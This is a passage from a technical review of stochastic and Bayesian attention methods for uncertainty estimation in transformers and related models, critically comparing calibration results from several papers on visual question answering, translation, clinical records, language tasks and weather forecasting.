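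This makes it hard to read the spread as doubt about where to attend. In "Anna and Maria agree", a head that collects the subject of the verb may need to attend equally to both names. In "Anna told Maria that she had won", a head that resolves "she" may divide its attention because the pronoun could refer to either woman. If the scores are the same in both cases, the spread is too, although only the second case involves doubt.

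Repeated predictions can still be informative. The attention weights sampled in early layers change the queries and keys of later ones, and some predictions are more sensitive than others to these changes. Dropout is similar in that it deletes at a fixed rate but its effect depends on the input. The spread of repeated predictions measures sensitivity to noise in the attention weights, which does not necessarily track errors.

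### Visual questions, translation and fine-tuning

The main test of uncertainty used VQA-v2, a large set of questions about photographs, and a transformer-like model with six layers that combine image and text. Fan and colleagues also tested the model after adding random noise to the image features. The metric PAvPU is higher when more answers are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain.

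| Attention | Accuracy | Accuracy, noisy images | PAvPU | PAvPU, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 66.95 | 61.25 | 70.04 | 65.34 |
| Lognormal, contextual prior | 66.93 | 61.58 | 70.14 | 65.60 |
| Weibull, fixed prior | 66.93 | 61.60 | 70.09 | 65.62 |
| Weibull, contextual prior | 67.02 | 62.89 | 71.21 | 66.75 |

The best version improves accuracy by a negligible 0.07 points on clean images and by 1.64 points on noisy ones. PAvPU rises by 1.17 and 1.41 points, respectively. The PAvPU comparison is uneven because the soft-attention model's uncertainty came from dropout alone, while the Bayesian models' came from both dropout and random attention.

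Random attention probably contributed very little to these results. The Weibull models used k = 1,000, at which an attention weight of 0.75 stays between 0.7493 and 0.7507 in 95% of draws. Both models had the same small amount of noise, but only the one with the contextual prior clearly improved. The gain probably came from the prior's pull on the scores during training, which does not depend on k.

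The lognormal model used σ = 10⁻⁹, so small that multiplying a number by exp(σε) leaves it unchanged in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Its prior was so wide, with a standard deviation of 10⁹, that the KL term had practically no effect either. The model was effectively soft attention, so the differences of up to 0.33 points between its scores and those of soft attention give a rough idea of how much two runs of the same model can differ. The best Weibull model's gains are well above 0.33 points on noisy images and in PAvPU, but not in accuracy on clean images.

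A similar pattern appears in a test on Cora, where the task is to classify scientific papers linked by citations. The best Weibull model used a large amount of noise (k = 1) and reached 83.81% accuracy, compared with 83.00% for ordinary attention. A lognormal model with almost no noise (σ = 10⁻¹⁵) reached 83.34%, so something other than random attention produced part of the difference.

For German–English translation, Fan and colleagues set k = 5, which adds enough noise for a weight of 0.75 to range from about 0.59 to 0.86. Their model scored 33.81 BLEU, 1.04 above soft attention, with a spread of only 0.02 over repeated runs. It was the LSTM from the 2018 work, with random weights in its single attention step, so the result is weak evidence about random attention in a deep transformer.

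Fan and colleagues then fine-tuned ALBERT on ten standard language tasks, starting from the published deterministic checkpoint. They used a different k for each task, from 5 to 2,000. On the four tasks with k of at least 1,000, which had almost no noise, scores changed by −0.1 to +0.4 points. On the other six, scores rose by 0.5 to 2.0 points. This is some evidence that noise during fine-tuning helps, but a search over k would produce the same pattern if it resulted in very little noise for tasks where noise didn't help.

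### Bayesian attention belief networks

Zhang and colleagues designed the Bayesian attention belief network to remove the fixed noise level. It treats the unnormalised attention weights of all layers as a hierarchy of gamma variables. The shape parameter of each layer's gamma distribution depends on the input and on the weights drawn in earlier layers. Normalising gamma variables with a common rate gives a Dirichlet distribution, so the prior over each layer's attention weights is Dirichlet, given the earlier draws.

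In practice, the shape parameters come from a small network applied to the layer's keys, followed by a softmax, just as in Fan and colleagues' contextual prior. The hierarchy arises because the keys in each layer already depend on earlier random weights. The new part is q. It is still a Weibull distribution for each query and key, but its k now varies:

k = exp(s) + ρ × (a learned positive number).

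Here ρ is a constant, set to 1.5 in the experiments on visual questions. The learned number comes from a chain of small layers that starts from the ordinary attention weights of the model's first layer. Suppose the second term is 1.5 for both positions in the earlier example. Then k is 4.5 for the position with score ln 3 and 2.5 for the other, and the standard deviation of S is 25% of its mean for the first and 43% for the second. The formula therefore gives higher scores less relative noise, and the learned part can adjust this for each pair of positions.

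Zhang and colleagues plot the standard deviation divided by the mean for every query and key in two visual questions. In one of them, the model is mostly certain except for the query "ball". With Bayesian attention modules, this ratio would be constant across the plot. The plot shows that the noise varies, but Zhang and colleagues do not test whether a high ratio coincides with errors.

Drawing u between 0 and 1 caused numerical problems, so Zhang and colleagues drew it between 0.1 and 0.9. This cuts off the lowest and highest tenth of every distribution, so the noise used in training is narrower than the complete Weibull that the KL formula assumes.

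Removing the learned part of k reduced accuracy on visual questions from 66.92 to 44.62. A plausible reason is that k then equals exp(s), which is close to zero for low scores, and a Weibull distribution with k near zero occasionally produces enormous values. Zhang and colleagues also add a learned term, multiplied by one millionth, to the Weibull's scale. Removing this term reduced accuracy by only 0.14 points but lowered PAvPU from 72.21 to 69.99, far more than the difference between random and ordinary attention on the same test. Either this tiny term matters for positions with extremely low scores, or PAvPU varies more than the reported spreads of 0.03 to 0.04.

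Converting a pretrained model involves loading its parameters, adding a few small linear layers for the new distributions, and fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary attention on ALBERT, this raises the parameter count from 11.7 to 12.4 million and the time per training step from 0.26 to 0.41 seconds. The model beat Bayesian attention modules on all ten language tasks, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, and reached 34.23 BLEU in translation.

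Zhang and colleagues also reran the earlier method on visual questions, this time in a model with four layers.

| Attention | Accuracy | Accuracy, noisy images | PAvPU | PAvPU, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 66.74 | 63.58 | 71.96 | 68.29 |
| Bayesian attention modules | 66.82 | 63.98 | 72.01 | 68.58 |
| Belief network | 66.92 | 64.40 | 72.21 | 70.43 |

The gains from Bayesian attention modules are much smaller here. They improve accuracy on noisy images by 0.40 points instead of 1.64, and PAvPU on clean images by 0.05 points instead of 1.17. The two papers share their lead authors and most of their settings, so changing from six layers to four was enough to remove most of the effect. The belief network does better, but its only sizeable gain is 2.14 points of PAvPU on noisy images.

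### Calibration on unfamiliar text

The strongest evidence for belief networks comes from tests on text from a new source. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used pretrained encoders, on one dataset and tested them on another for the same task. For the inference task, for instance, which is to predict whether one sentence follows from another, they trained the models on picture descriptions and tested them on a wider range of genres. The table gives results on the second dataset, with expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

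| Task and model | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, belief network | ECE, soft | ECE, attention modules | ECE, belief network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 73.52 | 74.32 | 7.03 | 6.40 | 5.09 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 78.79 | 79.86 | 3.62 | 2.94 | 2.67 |
| Paraphrase, BERT | 87.63 | 88.32 | 8.51 | 9.21 | 7.43 |
| Paraphrase, RoBERTa | 86.72 | 87.31 | 9.55 | 9.50 | 9.42 |
| Commonsense, BERT | 34.48 | 36.23 | 12.62 | 12.49 | 11.82 |
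| Commonsense, RoBERTa | 41.68 | 43.11 | 11.93 | 11.21 | 9.72 |

The belief network lowers ECE in all six cases, by 0.13 to 2.21 points. On the familiar datasets, it lowers ECE in five of six cases. The exception is RoBERTa on inference, where ECE rises from 1.93 to 2.62. Bayesian attention modules lower ECE in nine of the twelve comparisons and raise it in three. The direction is consistent, although Zhang and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs for these figures.

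The comparison does not show whether a user needs random attention to get this benefit. It includes no ensemble, no Monte Carlo dropout, and no ordinary network with temperature scaling, which Mukhoti and Gal consider enough to even out such differences. For their tests on language tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe predicting with expected weights, not random draws. If the calibration tests worked the same way, the final predictions came from a single deterministic pass, and the improvement came from how training changed the parameters. The network would then be better calibrated, but it would provide no measure of how much its predictions vary between draws of the attention weights.

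Zhang and colleagues also attacked fine-tuned ALBERT models with programs that alter a sentence until the model changes its answer, making 1,000 attempts per model. With a program that introduces misspellings, the share of failed attacks rose from 23.5% to 28.0% on average over five tasks. With a program that uses BERT to propose substitute words, it rose from 29.6% to 32.4%. Most of the second gain comes from one task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where the share rose from 13.9% to 25.7%. On detecting duplicate questions, it fell from 48.8% to 42.8%. They credit the random connections for the added robustness, but the uneven results make a general effect doubtful.

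### Later variants and comparisons

*Knowledge-aware Bayesian Co-attention for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2023) reuses the Weibull weights but builds the prior from a lexicon of emotional words, so the model starts from outside knowledge and can depart from it where the lexicon is biased. The noise level is still set by hand.

*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the attention scores of a model that predicts electricity demand. Exponentiating the noisy scores gives the lognormal construction again, apart from a constant factor that cancels in the normalisation. Training learns a single noise scale, shared by all inputs. In an ablation, this noise reduced the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between a predicted distribution and the outcome, by 4.8% beyond what dropout and random parameters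 had already achieved. The paper interprets the noise as epistemic uncertainty about which past hours matter, but a single scale can hardly represent that.

*UAT-LITE* (2026) objects that methods like Fan and colleagues' require a modified architecture and retraining, which limits their use with pretrained models. The conversion procedure for belief networks only partly meets this objection, because it reuses the pretrained parameters but still has to fine-tune them. In October 2026, *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) still described the Bayesian perspective on transformers as underexplored.

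In *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026) randomize the attention weights of a trained model without further training. They treat the softmax weights as probabilities, draw ν positions from them, and use the proportion of draws at each position as its new weight. With softmax weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and ν = 10, the first new weight has a standard deviation of 0.14. A larger ν reduces the noise. They choose ν on held-out data so that the random deviations in the output are about as large as the model's actual errors.

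As in Bayesian attention modules, one global number sets the noise level and the attention weights determine the rest of the distribution. The output varies most when attention is divided among tokens with very different value vectors. Yadav and colleagues say the method is not Bayesian because it has no prior over the parameters. In weather forecasting, time-series forecasting and regression, they report that it had the best calibration before rescaling of any method tested, and that adaptation took almost a thousand times less computation than with the next-best method.

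Their closest competitor is the method in *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention* (2021), which replaces the softmax with Gumbel-Softmax and adds a random choice among learned reference points. In that paper's own tests on unfamiliar text, the method estimated uncertainty about as well as the alternatives. Yadav and colleagues also compare their method with Monte Carlo dropout and several methods that put distributions over parameters, but not with Bayesian attention modules or belief networks. Their result makes that missing comparison more important, because it suggests that fitting a noise level to observed errors may achieve much of what the earlier methods used a prior and an ELBO to achieve.

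## Attention that takes account of noisy or uncertain inputs

Bayesian attention modules add the same amount of noise to the attention scores for every input. This is a limitation for data such as hospital records, where some measurements are recent and reliable while others are missing or faulty, and it would be more useful to add more noise for the doubtful ones. Three systems attempt something like this. *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict the noise level for each input. *UAT-LITE* estimates uncertainty from dropout in a model that is already trained. The stochastic attention of Yadav and colleagues derives its noise from the attention weights and value vectors, then scales it to match the model's errors.

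Only Heo and colleagues fit an approximate posterior, over the network's parameters rather than its attention scores. The prior and the data determine how wide a posterior is, whereas a designer or a tuning procedure sets the size of added noise. Added noise can still produce good prediction intervals, but we can't infer from its size where the model should attend unless experiments show a link between the two.

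### Predicting a noise level

Heo and colleagues built on RETAIN, a recurrent model for patient records, so their results don't come from transformers. RETAIN uses two recurrent networks that read the record backwards. One produces a score for each time step, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights. The other produces gates between −1 and 1 that scale the components of each step's embedding. A single linear layer then turns the weighted sum of the scaled embeddings into the log-odds of an outcome such as death in hospital, so the log-odds split into one contribution per measurement plus a constant.

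The new version makes the attention scores and the inputs to the gate functions Gaussian. Each recurrent network now outputs a mean and a standard deviation σ that depend on the input, and the model draws a value z from this distribution before applying the softmax or the gate function. The model can therefore set the strength of attention separately from its noise. A yes-or-no choice with probability μ doesn't allow this, because its variance is always μ(1 − μ), so it can't give a measurement half weight with little uncertainty.

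The parameters of the recurrent networks are also random, with a Gaussian prior centred on zero and Monte Carlo dropout as the approximate posterior. Heo and colleagues intend the random parameters to represent a shortage of data, as with rare diseases, and the random scores to represent noise that differs between patients. At test time, they sample both the parameters and the scores and average the predictions.

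### Why one KL term vanishes

Writing ω for the random parameters, the ELBO for this model is

E_q[log p(y | x, z, ω)] − KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω)) − KL(q(z | x, y, ω) ‖ p(z | x, ω)).

The exact posterior over the scores z depends on the outcome y, for example on whether the patient died. That outcome is unknown at test time, so Heo and colleagues drop y from q and set q(z) equal to p(z | x, ω). The last term is then zero by construction. Under the dropout approximation, the other KL term becomes a penalty on the squared size of the underlying parameters M. The training objective is therefore

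Σ log p(y | x, z) − λ‖M‖²,

with a random draw of ω and z for each example. In practice this means training with dropout, weight decay and a learned amount of attention noise. As in hard attention, the model averages the log-likelihood over the prior and never infers z from the outcome.

This objective doesn't reward noise, because for a given input and output layer, the average log-likelihood over random draws of z can't exceed its value at the best single z. Suppose the log-odds are 1 and the outcome is positive, which gives a log-likelihood of −0.31. If noise moves the log-odds to 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average falls to −0.41. With a negative outcome, it falls by the same amount, from −1.31 to −1.41. Perfect optimisation of a sufficiently flexible network would therefore shrink σ to zero. In real training, σ probably stays large where noise does little harm to the prediction.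 A large σ may therefore indicate that a measurement hardly matters to the output, rather than that its quality is doubtful.

### Results on patient records

Heo and colleagues ran tests on six yes-or-no prediction tasks. Four used 4,000 intensive-care records, each covering 48 hours and 36 physiological signals. The other two were predicting pancreatic cancer from eleven years of check-ups for 3,699 people and predicting sepsis from 22,395 hospital records. The table compares RETAIN without attention noise, with noise that does not depend on the input, and with noise predicted from the input. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. ECE is in percentage points.

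| Task | AUROC, no noise | AUROC, fixed | AUROC, predicted | ECE, no noise | ECE, fixed | ECE, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.783 | 7.23 | 5.03 | 4.22 |
| Stay under three days | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 2.04 | 2.74 | 1.43 |
| Cardiac condition | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 5.70 | 3.55 | 3.33 |
| Recovery from surgery | 0.883 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 4.89 | 4.87 | 4.46 |
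| Pancreatic cancer | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.860 | 5.45 | 4.51 | 3.61 |
| Sepsis | 0.797 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 3.05 | 2.04 | 1.78 |

Predicted noise gives the lowest ECE of the three versions on every task. Averaged over the six tasks, ECE falls from 4.73 without noise to 3.79 with fixed noise and 3.14 with predicted noise, so noise that ignores the input accounts for about 60% of the improvement. Part of that may come from averaging over dropout, which the version without noise did not do. The gains in AUROC are small, and most of the reported intervals overlap.

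In a better test, Heo and colleagues ran each model 30 times per patient and withheld the prediction when the results varied too much. This time the ordinary RETAIN model also used Monte Carlo dropout. In the sepsis task, with thresholds set so that each model answered correctly for 70% of patients, the ordinary model answered wrongly for 2.51% and the predicted-noise model for 0.80%. Attention noise therefore seems to add information about likely errors that dropout doesn't give. However, the test left out the fixed-noise version, so it can't show that this information comes from making the noise depend on the input.

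Heo and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the intensive-care data. The predicted-noise model still did better, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.769, but both models scored slightly higher than on clean data, so the noise was probably too mild to test much. When they raised the share of missing values from 92% to 97%, the scores were 0.737 and 0.713 respectively. They do not report whether σ rose for the corrupted or missing entries, which would have been the most direct check.

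### Agreement with clinicians

Clinicians marked the variables they considered meaningful for 20 people, one man and one woman from each of ten age groups. The model without noise selected 75% of the marked variables and correctly left out 68% of the others. With predicted noise, these figures rose to 87% and 82%. The improvement is sizeable, but the sample is small, and the comparison tests which variables received attention, not the variances. Agreement with clinicians also shows only that an explanation is medically plausible, since the model's prediction might still depend on something else.

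Heo and colleagues discuss the variances themselves for only one patient, with the help of a physician. The patient had just gone onto a ventilator, and their consciousness score had dropped from 15 to 10. The model attended to both with little noise. Its attention was noisier for a heart rate of 57, slightly below the normal range, and for urine output, which had no earlier value for comparison. The model without noise also attended to two blood pressure readings that were within the normal range. These variances look sensible, but one patient is not enough to show that they usually do.

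### Dropout as a control on attention

*UAT-LITE* runs a fine-tuned BERT classifier ten times with dropout on, without changing its parameters, and averages the ten outputs to get the final prediction. After each pass, it calculates the standard deviation of each component of a token's embedding over the passes so far, then averages these into one number, U, for that token. The next pass multiplies each attention score by exp(−λU), where λ = 0.5 and U is, by default, the value for the query token.

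Because the querying token has only one U, all its attention scores shrink by the same factor. In the first section's example, "the", "river" and "bank" have scores of 0, 2 and 1. If U is 0.2 for the querying token, the factor is 0.905 and the weights change from 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245 to 0.104, 0.638 and 0.258. The weights become slightly more even, but their ranking stays the same. The default version therefore can't single out an unstable token among those the querying token attends to, although *UAT-LITE* describes the method as reducing the contribution of unstable tokens.

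Another version uses the U of the token that supplies the key, so it treats positions differently. Its flaw is that an uncertain token gains weight when its attention score is negative. For example, multiplying a score of −2 by 0.905 raises it to −1.81. This version gave the lowest ECE on two of three tasks but sharply reduced accuracy on the third.

It is also doubtful that U measures uncertainty about meaning. The method calculates U at the embedding layer, before attention brings in any context. If dropout at a rate of 0.1 acts directly on an embedding, the standard deviation of each component is a third of its absolute value, whatever the rest of the sentence. In one check, *UAT-LITE* multiplies all input embeddings by a constant. A stable measure should rank the tokens in nearly the same order afterwards, but the rank correlations were only 0.10 to 0.23. Much of the ranking may come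 from the random dropout draws.

A few hand-picked phrases also gave odd results. The final prediction was more uncertain for "bank account", where the meaning is clear (0.30), than for "bank closed", the paper's ambiguous example (0.01).

### Calibration and running cost

The main tasks were to decide whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table gives ECE in percentage points.

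| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BERT | 18.68 | 8.16 | 5.31 | 10.72 |
| UAT-LITE | 16.47 | 6.38 | 6.08 | 9.64 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 16.00 | 5.65 | 5.01 | 8.89 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.88 | 1.48 | 1.63 | 3.66 |

The attention method improves ECE over unmodified BERT by an average of 10%, half the 20% reported in the paper's abstract, and makes it worse on film reviews. Plain Monte Carlo dropout does better on all three tasks without changing the attention scores. Two other dropout baselines do worse, with average ECEs of 10.1 and 11.6, so the effect of the attention adjustment is unclear. Temperature scaling does far better than all of these methods. Adding it to the attention method gives an ECE of 3.84, slightly worse than temperature scaling alone.

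A lower ECE could be less useful than a better ranking of answers by risk, which a system needs to abstain well. *UAT-LITE* measures this ranking by averaging the error rate as a model answers more questions, from most to least confident. Compared with unmodified BERT, the method improved this measure slightly on one of six datasets (from 0.3186 to 0.3177 on SQuAD), left it unchanged on one and made it worse on four. These results don't support the paper's claim of more reliable abstention.

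The apparent gain on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs that mislead models relying on shared words, seems to have come from the model answering "does not follow" more often, without getting better at telling whether the second sentence follows from the first. Among shared-word pairs where it does not follow, accuracy rose from 18% to 30%. Accuracy across all shared-word pairs fell slightly, from 50% to 48%, so it must have dropped on the pairs where the second sentence does follow.

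The method is also slow. It took 1,427 milliseconds to process a batch of 32 texts on an A100 processor, 22.7 times as long as the 63 milliseconds ordinary BERT took. Temperature scaling added less than a millisecond.

### Locating variance on SQuAD

*UAT-LITE* also divides the variance of the output among the layers, using the law of total variance. This law splits the variance of a result into the variance caused by an earlier stage and the average variance that remains once that stage is fixed. Repeating the split from the last layer backwards gives each layer a share. The paper reports the shares for two questions, one that can be answered from its passage and one that can't.

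| Part of the model | Unanswerable, % per layer | Answerable, % per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Layers 1–4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Layers 5–8 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Layers 9–11 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| Output | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The percentages add up to 100 only after multiplying each by the number of layers it covers. They differ by at most 0.2 points between the two questions, yet the paper labels the late-layer variance "uncertainty consolidation" for the unanswerable question and "confident reasoning" for the answerable one. With so small a difference, those labels must come from knowing which question is answerable.

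A decomposition of this kind can't by itself explain a decision. Suppose an output score is the sum of a fixed part, early-layer noise with variance 1 and late-layer noise with variance 3. The two noise sources account for 25% and 75% of the variance whether the fixed part is +5, which means "answerable", or −5, which means "unanswerable". Converting variances to shares also discards the total variance, which is what is most likely to differ between a confident and an uncertain prediction. The shares also depend on where the method adds noise. It uses dropout rates of 0.1 for embeddings, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for the feed-forward parts of each layer.

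The decomposition therefore shows at most where the variance is, and *UAT-LITE* describes the shares as diagnostic, not causal. Explaining a decision would require changing something in a late layer and checking whether the answer changes.

The dropout rates also weaken the Bayesian interpretation of Monte Carlo dropout. BERT normally trains with a rate of 0.1 throughout, so sampling at 0.2 and 0.3 draws from a different distribution than the one used in training. *UAT-LITE* fits no posterior of its own and does not adjust the size of its noise to observed errors.

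### What ν controls and how to tune it

In Yadav and colleagues' stochastic attention, ν is the number of positions that each query draws at random. With ν = 1, the output is the value vector at a single position. The variance of the output is the variance of one sampled value vector divided by ν. In the "river bank" example, the ordinary output is (0.755, 0.335). With ν = 10, the two components of the stochastic output have standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.15, and halving these requires ν = 40.

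To choose ν, Yadav and colleagues measure two distances on each held-out example. R is the distance between a random prediction and the ordinary one, and Z is the distance between the true value and the ordinary prediction. They pick the ν that minimises the average of (R − Z)². This average is the variance of R plus the squared difference between Z and the mean of R. The variance term favours less noise than an exact match between Z and the mean of R would require.

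R shrinks roughly as a power of ν, so a straight line fitted to log R against log ν guides the search for ν. In a weather model with 108 million parameters, the search took three minutes and gave ν = 9. Repeating it 20 times with different training data gave values from 7 to 12. Using separate values of ν for each layer or head made almost no difference to calibration.

### Weather forecasts and other tests

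The weather model, ClimaX, predicted a pressure-related field three days ahead for the whole globe. Yadav and colleagues made 19 random forecasts each time and ranked the true value among them. If the forecasts are calibrated, every rank is equally common. The calibration error in the table measures how far the ranks are from that even distribution, so zero is best. Rescaling multiplies the spread of a method's forecasts by one fitted number.

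| Method | Error before rescaling | Error after rescaling | Interval width | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic attention | 0.047 | not rescaled | 672 | 3 minutes |
| Contextual dropout | 0.115 | 0.069 | 932 | 35 hours |
| MultiSWAG | 0.224 | 0.068 | 972 | 12 days |
| Hierarchical stochastic attention | 0.186 | 0.041 | 2,453 | 33 hours |

Contextual dropout learns dropout rates that depend on the input, and MultiSWAG combines distributions over the parameters of ten separately trained models. Before rescaling, stochastic attention is much better calibrated than all of these methods. After rescaling, hierarchical stochastic attention is slightly better calibrated than stochastic attention, but its intervals are more than three times as wide and its forecasts are much less accurate.

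The narrow intervals of stochastic attention contained the true value only 80% of the time, below the 90% target, whereas those of the rescaled competitors contained it 92–93% of the time. If forecast errors were Gaussian, cutting an interval's coverage from 92.5% to 80% would make it 28% narrower, which matches the drop in width from 932 for contextual dropout to 672 for stochastic attention. The difference in coverage could therefore explain the whole width advantage over contextual dropout, though the saving in preparation time is much harder to dispute.

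Noise also reduces accuracy somewhat. The output of each attention step is correct on average, but later nonlinear layers do not preserve that average. The correlation between forecast and true anomalies fell from 0.968 for the ordinary forecast to 0.957 for the mean of the 19 random ones. The best ν depends on the measure used. The continuous ranked probability score, which measures both accuracy and calibration, was best at ν = 25, where the calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.093.

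In time-series forecasting, stochastic attention had the lowest calibration error in six of eight settings, even when competing methods were rescaled. It also had the lowest calibration error before rescaling on six of eight small regression tasks, but the quality of its intervals depended heavily on the underlying model. On the three tasks that the model predicted best, 90% intervals contained 87–89% of the true values. On the wine-quality task, which the model predicted poorly, they contained 36%. Tuning had already chosen ν = 1 for that task, the noisiest setting available, so the method could not widen the intervals further.

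### Inputs beyond the training range

Yadav and colleagues also tested whether the intervals widen enough on unfamiliar inputs. For one feature at a time, they removed the examples with the highest 10% of values, retrained every model on the rest and tested it on the removed examples. The 90% intervals of stochastic attention contained only 49% of the true values, averaged over the eight regression tasks. Rescaled competitors, also tuned only on familiar data, reached 69–81%, though with wider intervals.

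This failure is unsurprising because nothing in the method's design requires the attention weights or the differences between value vectors to change when an input lies outside the training range. Tuning the scale on familiar data does not correct this. MultiSWAG, which uses ten separately trained models, had an average calibration error of 0.168 in the conditions where Yadav and colleagues ran it, compared with 0.205 for stochastic attention in the same conditions. They attribute the difference to epistemic uncertainty, which stochastic attention in a single network does not capture, and suggest combining the two methods.

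## Distributions over parameters compared with distributions over attention

MultiSWAG, which puts distributions over the network's parameters, did better than stochastic attention on inputs beyond the training range. Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (*Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, 2021) tried distributions over parameters and over attention in the same small transformers. They concluded that inference over parameters did not work well and that it was better to put the distributions over attention. Later work on large language models has had more success with distributions over parameters, but it uses different methods.

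### How the two kinds of randomness behave

Suppose a model computes its output as w × x, and training leaves w with a standard deviation of 0.1. The output then has a standard deviation of 0.1 when x = 1 and of 1 when x = 10. The spread grows as x moves away from zero, although no term in the training objective requires this. In a deep network the pattern is less regular, but the spread still depends on how sensitive the output is to the parameters for a given input.

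Random attention weights change only the proportions in which a layer mixes its value vectors. If those vectors are nearly the same at all positions, the layer's output hardly varies, however unusual the input is.

The two approaches overlap, because a random key matrix also makes the attention weights random. But each draw of the matrix applies to every position, so two positions with identical embeddings get identical scores in every draw. Bayesian attention modules give each position its own noise, so the two positions would get different weights.

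### The 2021 experiments

Cinquin and colleagues used two sets of synthetic series, each 24 steps long. In the one-step series, each value is a nonlinear function of the previous value plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.5. In the five-step series, each value depends on the previous five, and the noise variance is 0.1. Since they knew the true process, they could check the predicted variance directly. The other two tasks were labelling English words by part of speech, with about 205,000 training words, and recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with 48,000 training images. The transformers were tiny, with one attention layer (two for MNIST), one head per layer and 32 or 64 components per embedding.

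The baselines were ordinary maximum-likelihood training and an ensemble of 30 ordinary networks. Gaussian inference gives each parameter its own mean and standard deviation and learns both by maximising the ELBO. The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and fits a Gaussian around its parameters that is narrow in directions where a small change would worsen the fit. Concrete dropout learns the dropout rates during training. Gaussian attention adds noise to the attention scores, and Dirichlet attention draws the attention weights from a Dirichlet distribution.

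In the table, variance error is the mean squared error of the predicted variance, and ECE is in percentage points.

| Method | Log-likelihood, one-step series | Variance error, one-step series | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, MNIST | ECE, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −26.21 | 0.014 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 2.2 |
| Ensemble of 30 | −26.01 | 0.008 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| Gaussian parameters | −27.23 | 0.082 | 87.1 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
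| Laplace approximation | −26.28 | 0.021 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 3.5 |
| Concrete dropout | −25.77 | 0.007 | 96.4 | 98.1 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian attention | −26.16 | 0.029 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 2.3 |
| Dirichlet attention | −22.04 | 0.430 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 3.1 |

Gaussian inference over parameters did no better on MNIST than random guessing among the ten digits. Cinquin and colleagues also tried Laplace, logistic, Cauchy and Student distributions for the variational distribution q, and all scored between 9.9% and 10.2%.

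Not every distribution over parameters failed. The Laplace approximation kept an accuracy of 97.2%, though it was slightly worse than ordinary training. Concrete dropout, which is also a form of variational inference over parameters, had the best ECE and log-likelihood on MNIST. The method that failed learned a separate distribution for every parameter from scratch. Each parameter adds a KL penalty, and together these penalties may outweigh the data and hold the parameters near the prior. When Cinquin and colleagues restricted Gaussian inference to the first attention layer, MNIST accuracy rose to 95.9%, which fits this explanation.

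### The study of priors

Cinquin and colleagues suspected that the prior was a poor choice, so they trained 900 ordinary transformers and examined the distribution of the learned parameters to find a better one. No single distribution fitted all tasks. A Gaussian described the attention query matrix well on MNIST and part-of-speech tagging, while a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted it better on the synthetic series. Correlations between parameters were weak.

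Priors chosen from this study improved the log-likelihood in 19 of 20 comparisons. Most gains were below 5%, but on MNIST four of the five shapes of q gained between 27% and 33%. If the main results used the original Gaussian priors, these gains bring all four to a log-likelihood of about −2.32, close to the −2.30 of a model that gives every digit a probability of one tenth. The better priors therefore seem to have replaced confident wrong answers with uniform guesses, without improving digit recognition.

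The evidence for better priors is even weaker in *The Bayesian Transformer* (Cinquin, 2021), the thesis behind the paper. The thesis includes three more synthetic series, and on two of them the new priors lowered the log-likelihood in four of ten comparisons.

Cinquin and colleagues also sampled parameters from the priors and looked at the predictions before training. The original priors often produced confident predictions, while the new priors and both kinds of random attention produced nearly uniform ones, which is more sensible for a model that has seen no data. They suggest the underlying problem is the complicated relation between a distribution over parameters and the distribution over functions it implies. A distribution over attention weights is closer to a distribution over functions, and a Gaussian process is closer still because it puts the distribution on a layer's outputs.

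### Dirichlet attention with implicit gradients

Let m be the softmax weights for one query. Dirichlet attention draws the actual weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

α = a × m,

where the sharpness a is a positive number that training infers. To sample, the model draws a gamma variable with shape a × mᵢ for each position i and divides each by their total. The average weight at position i is mᵢ, and its standard deviation is

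√(mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (a + 1)).

For example, a position with a mean weight of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.14 if a = 10 and 0.05 if a = 100. If all inputs share one sharpness, the softmax weight alone determines the spread, which is the same limitation that lognormal and Weibull attention have with a fixed noise level.

Training needs the gradient of each gamma draw z with respect to its shape α. Let F(z | α) be the probability that a draw falls below z, and q(z) the density at z. If α changes slightly and z moves so as to stay at the same percentile, F remains constant. Differentiating gives the implicit gradient

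dz/dα = −(∂F/∂α) / q(z).

The formula does not require inverting F, and it works for any positive shape parameter, not only the whole numbers to which Kingma and Welling's construction is restricted. For a Gaussian, it gives a derivative of 1 with respect to the mean and ε with respect to the standard deviation, as ordinary reparameterisation does.

Cinquin and colleagues say that earlier Dirichlet attention required REINFORCE, but Deng and colleagues had already used implicit differentiation instead. Cinquin and colleagues' more important change is to infer only the sharpness of the distribution and set its mean with the ordinary softmax. The prior is centred on the same softmax weights, so the KL term mainly compares the learned sharpness with the prior's and puts almost no constraint on where the model attends.

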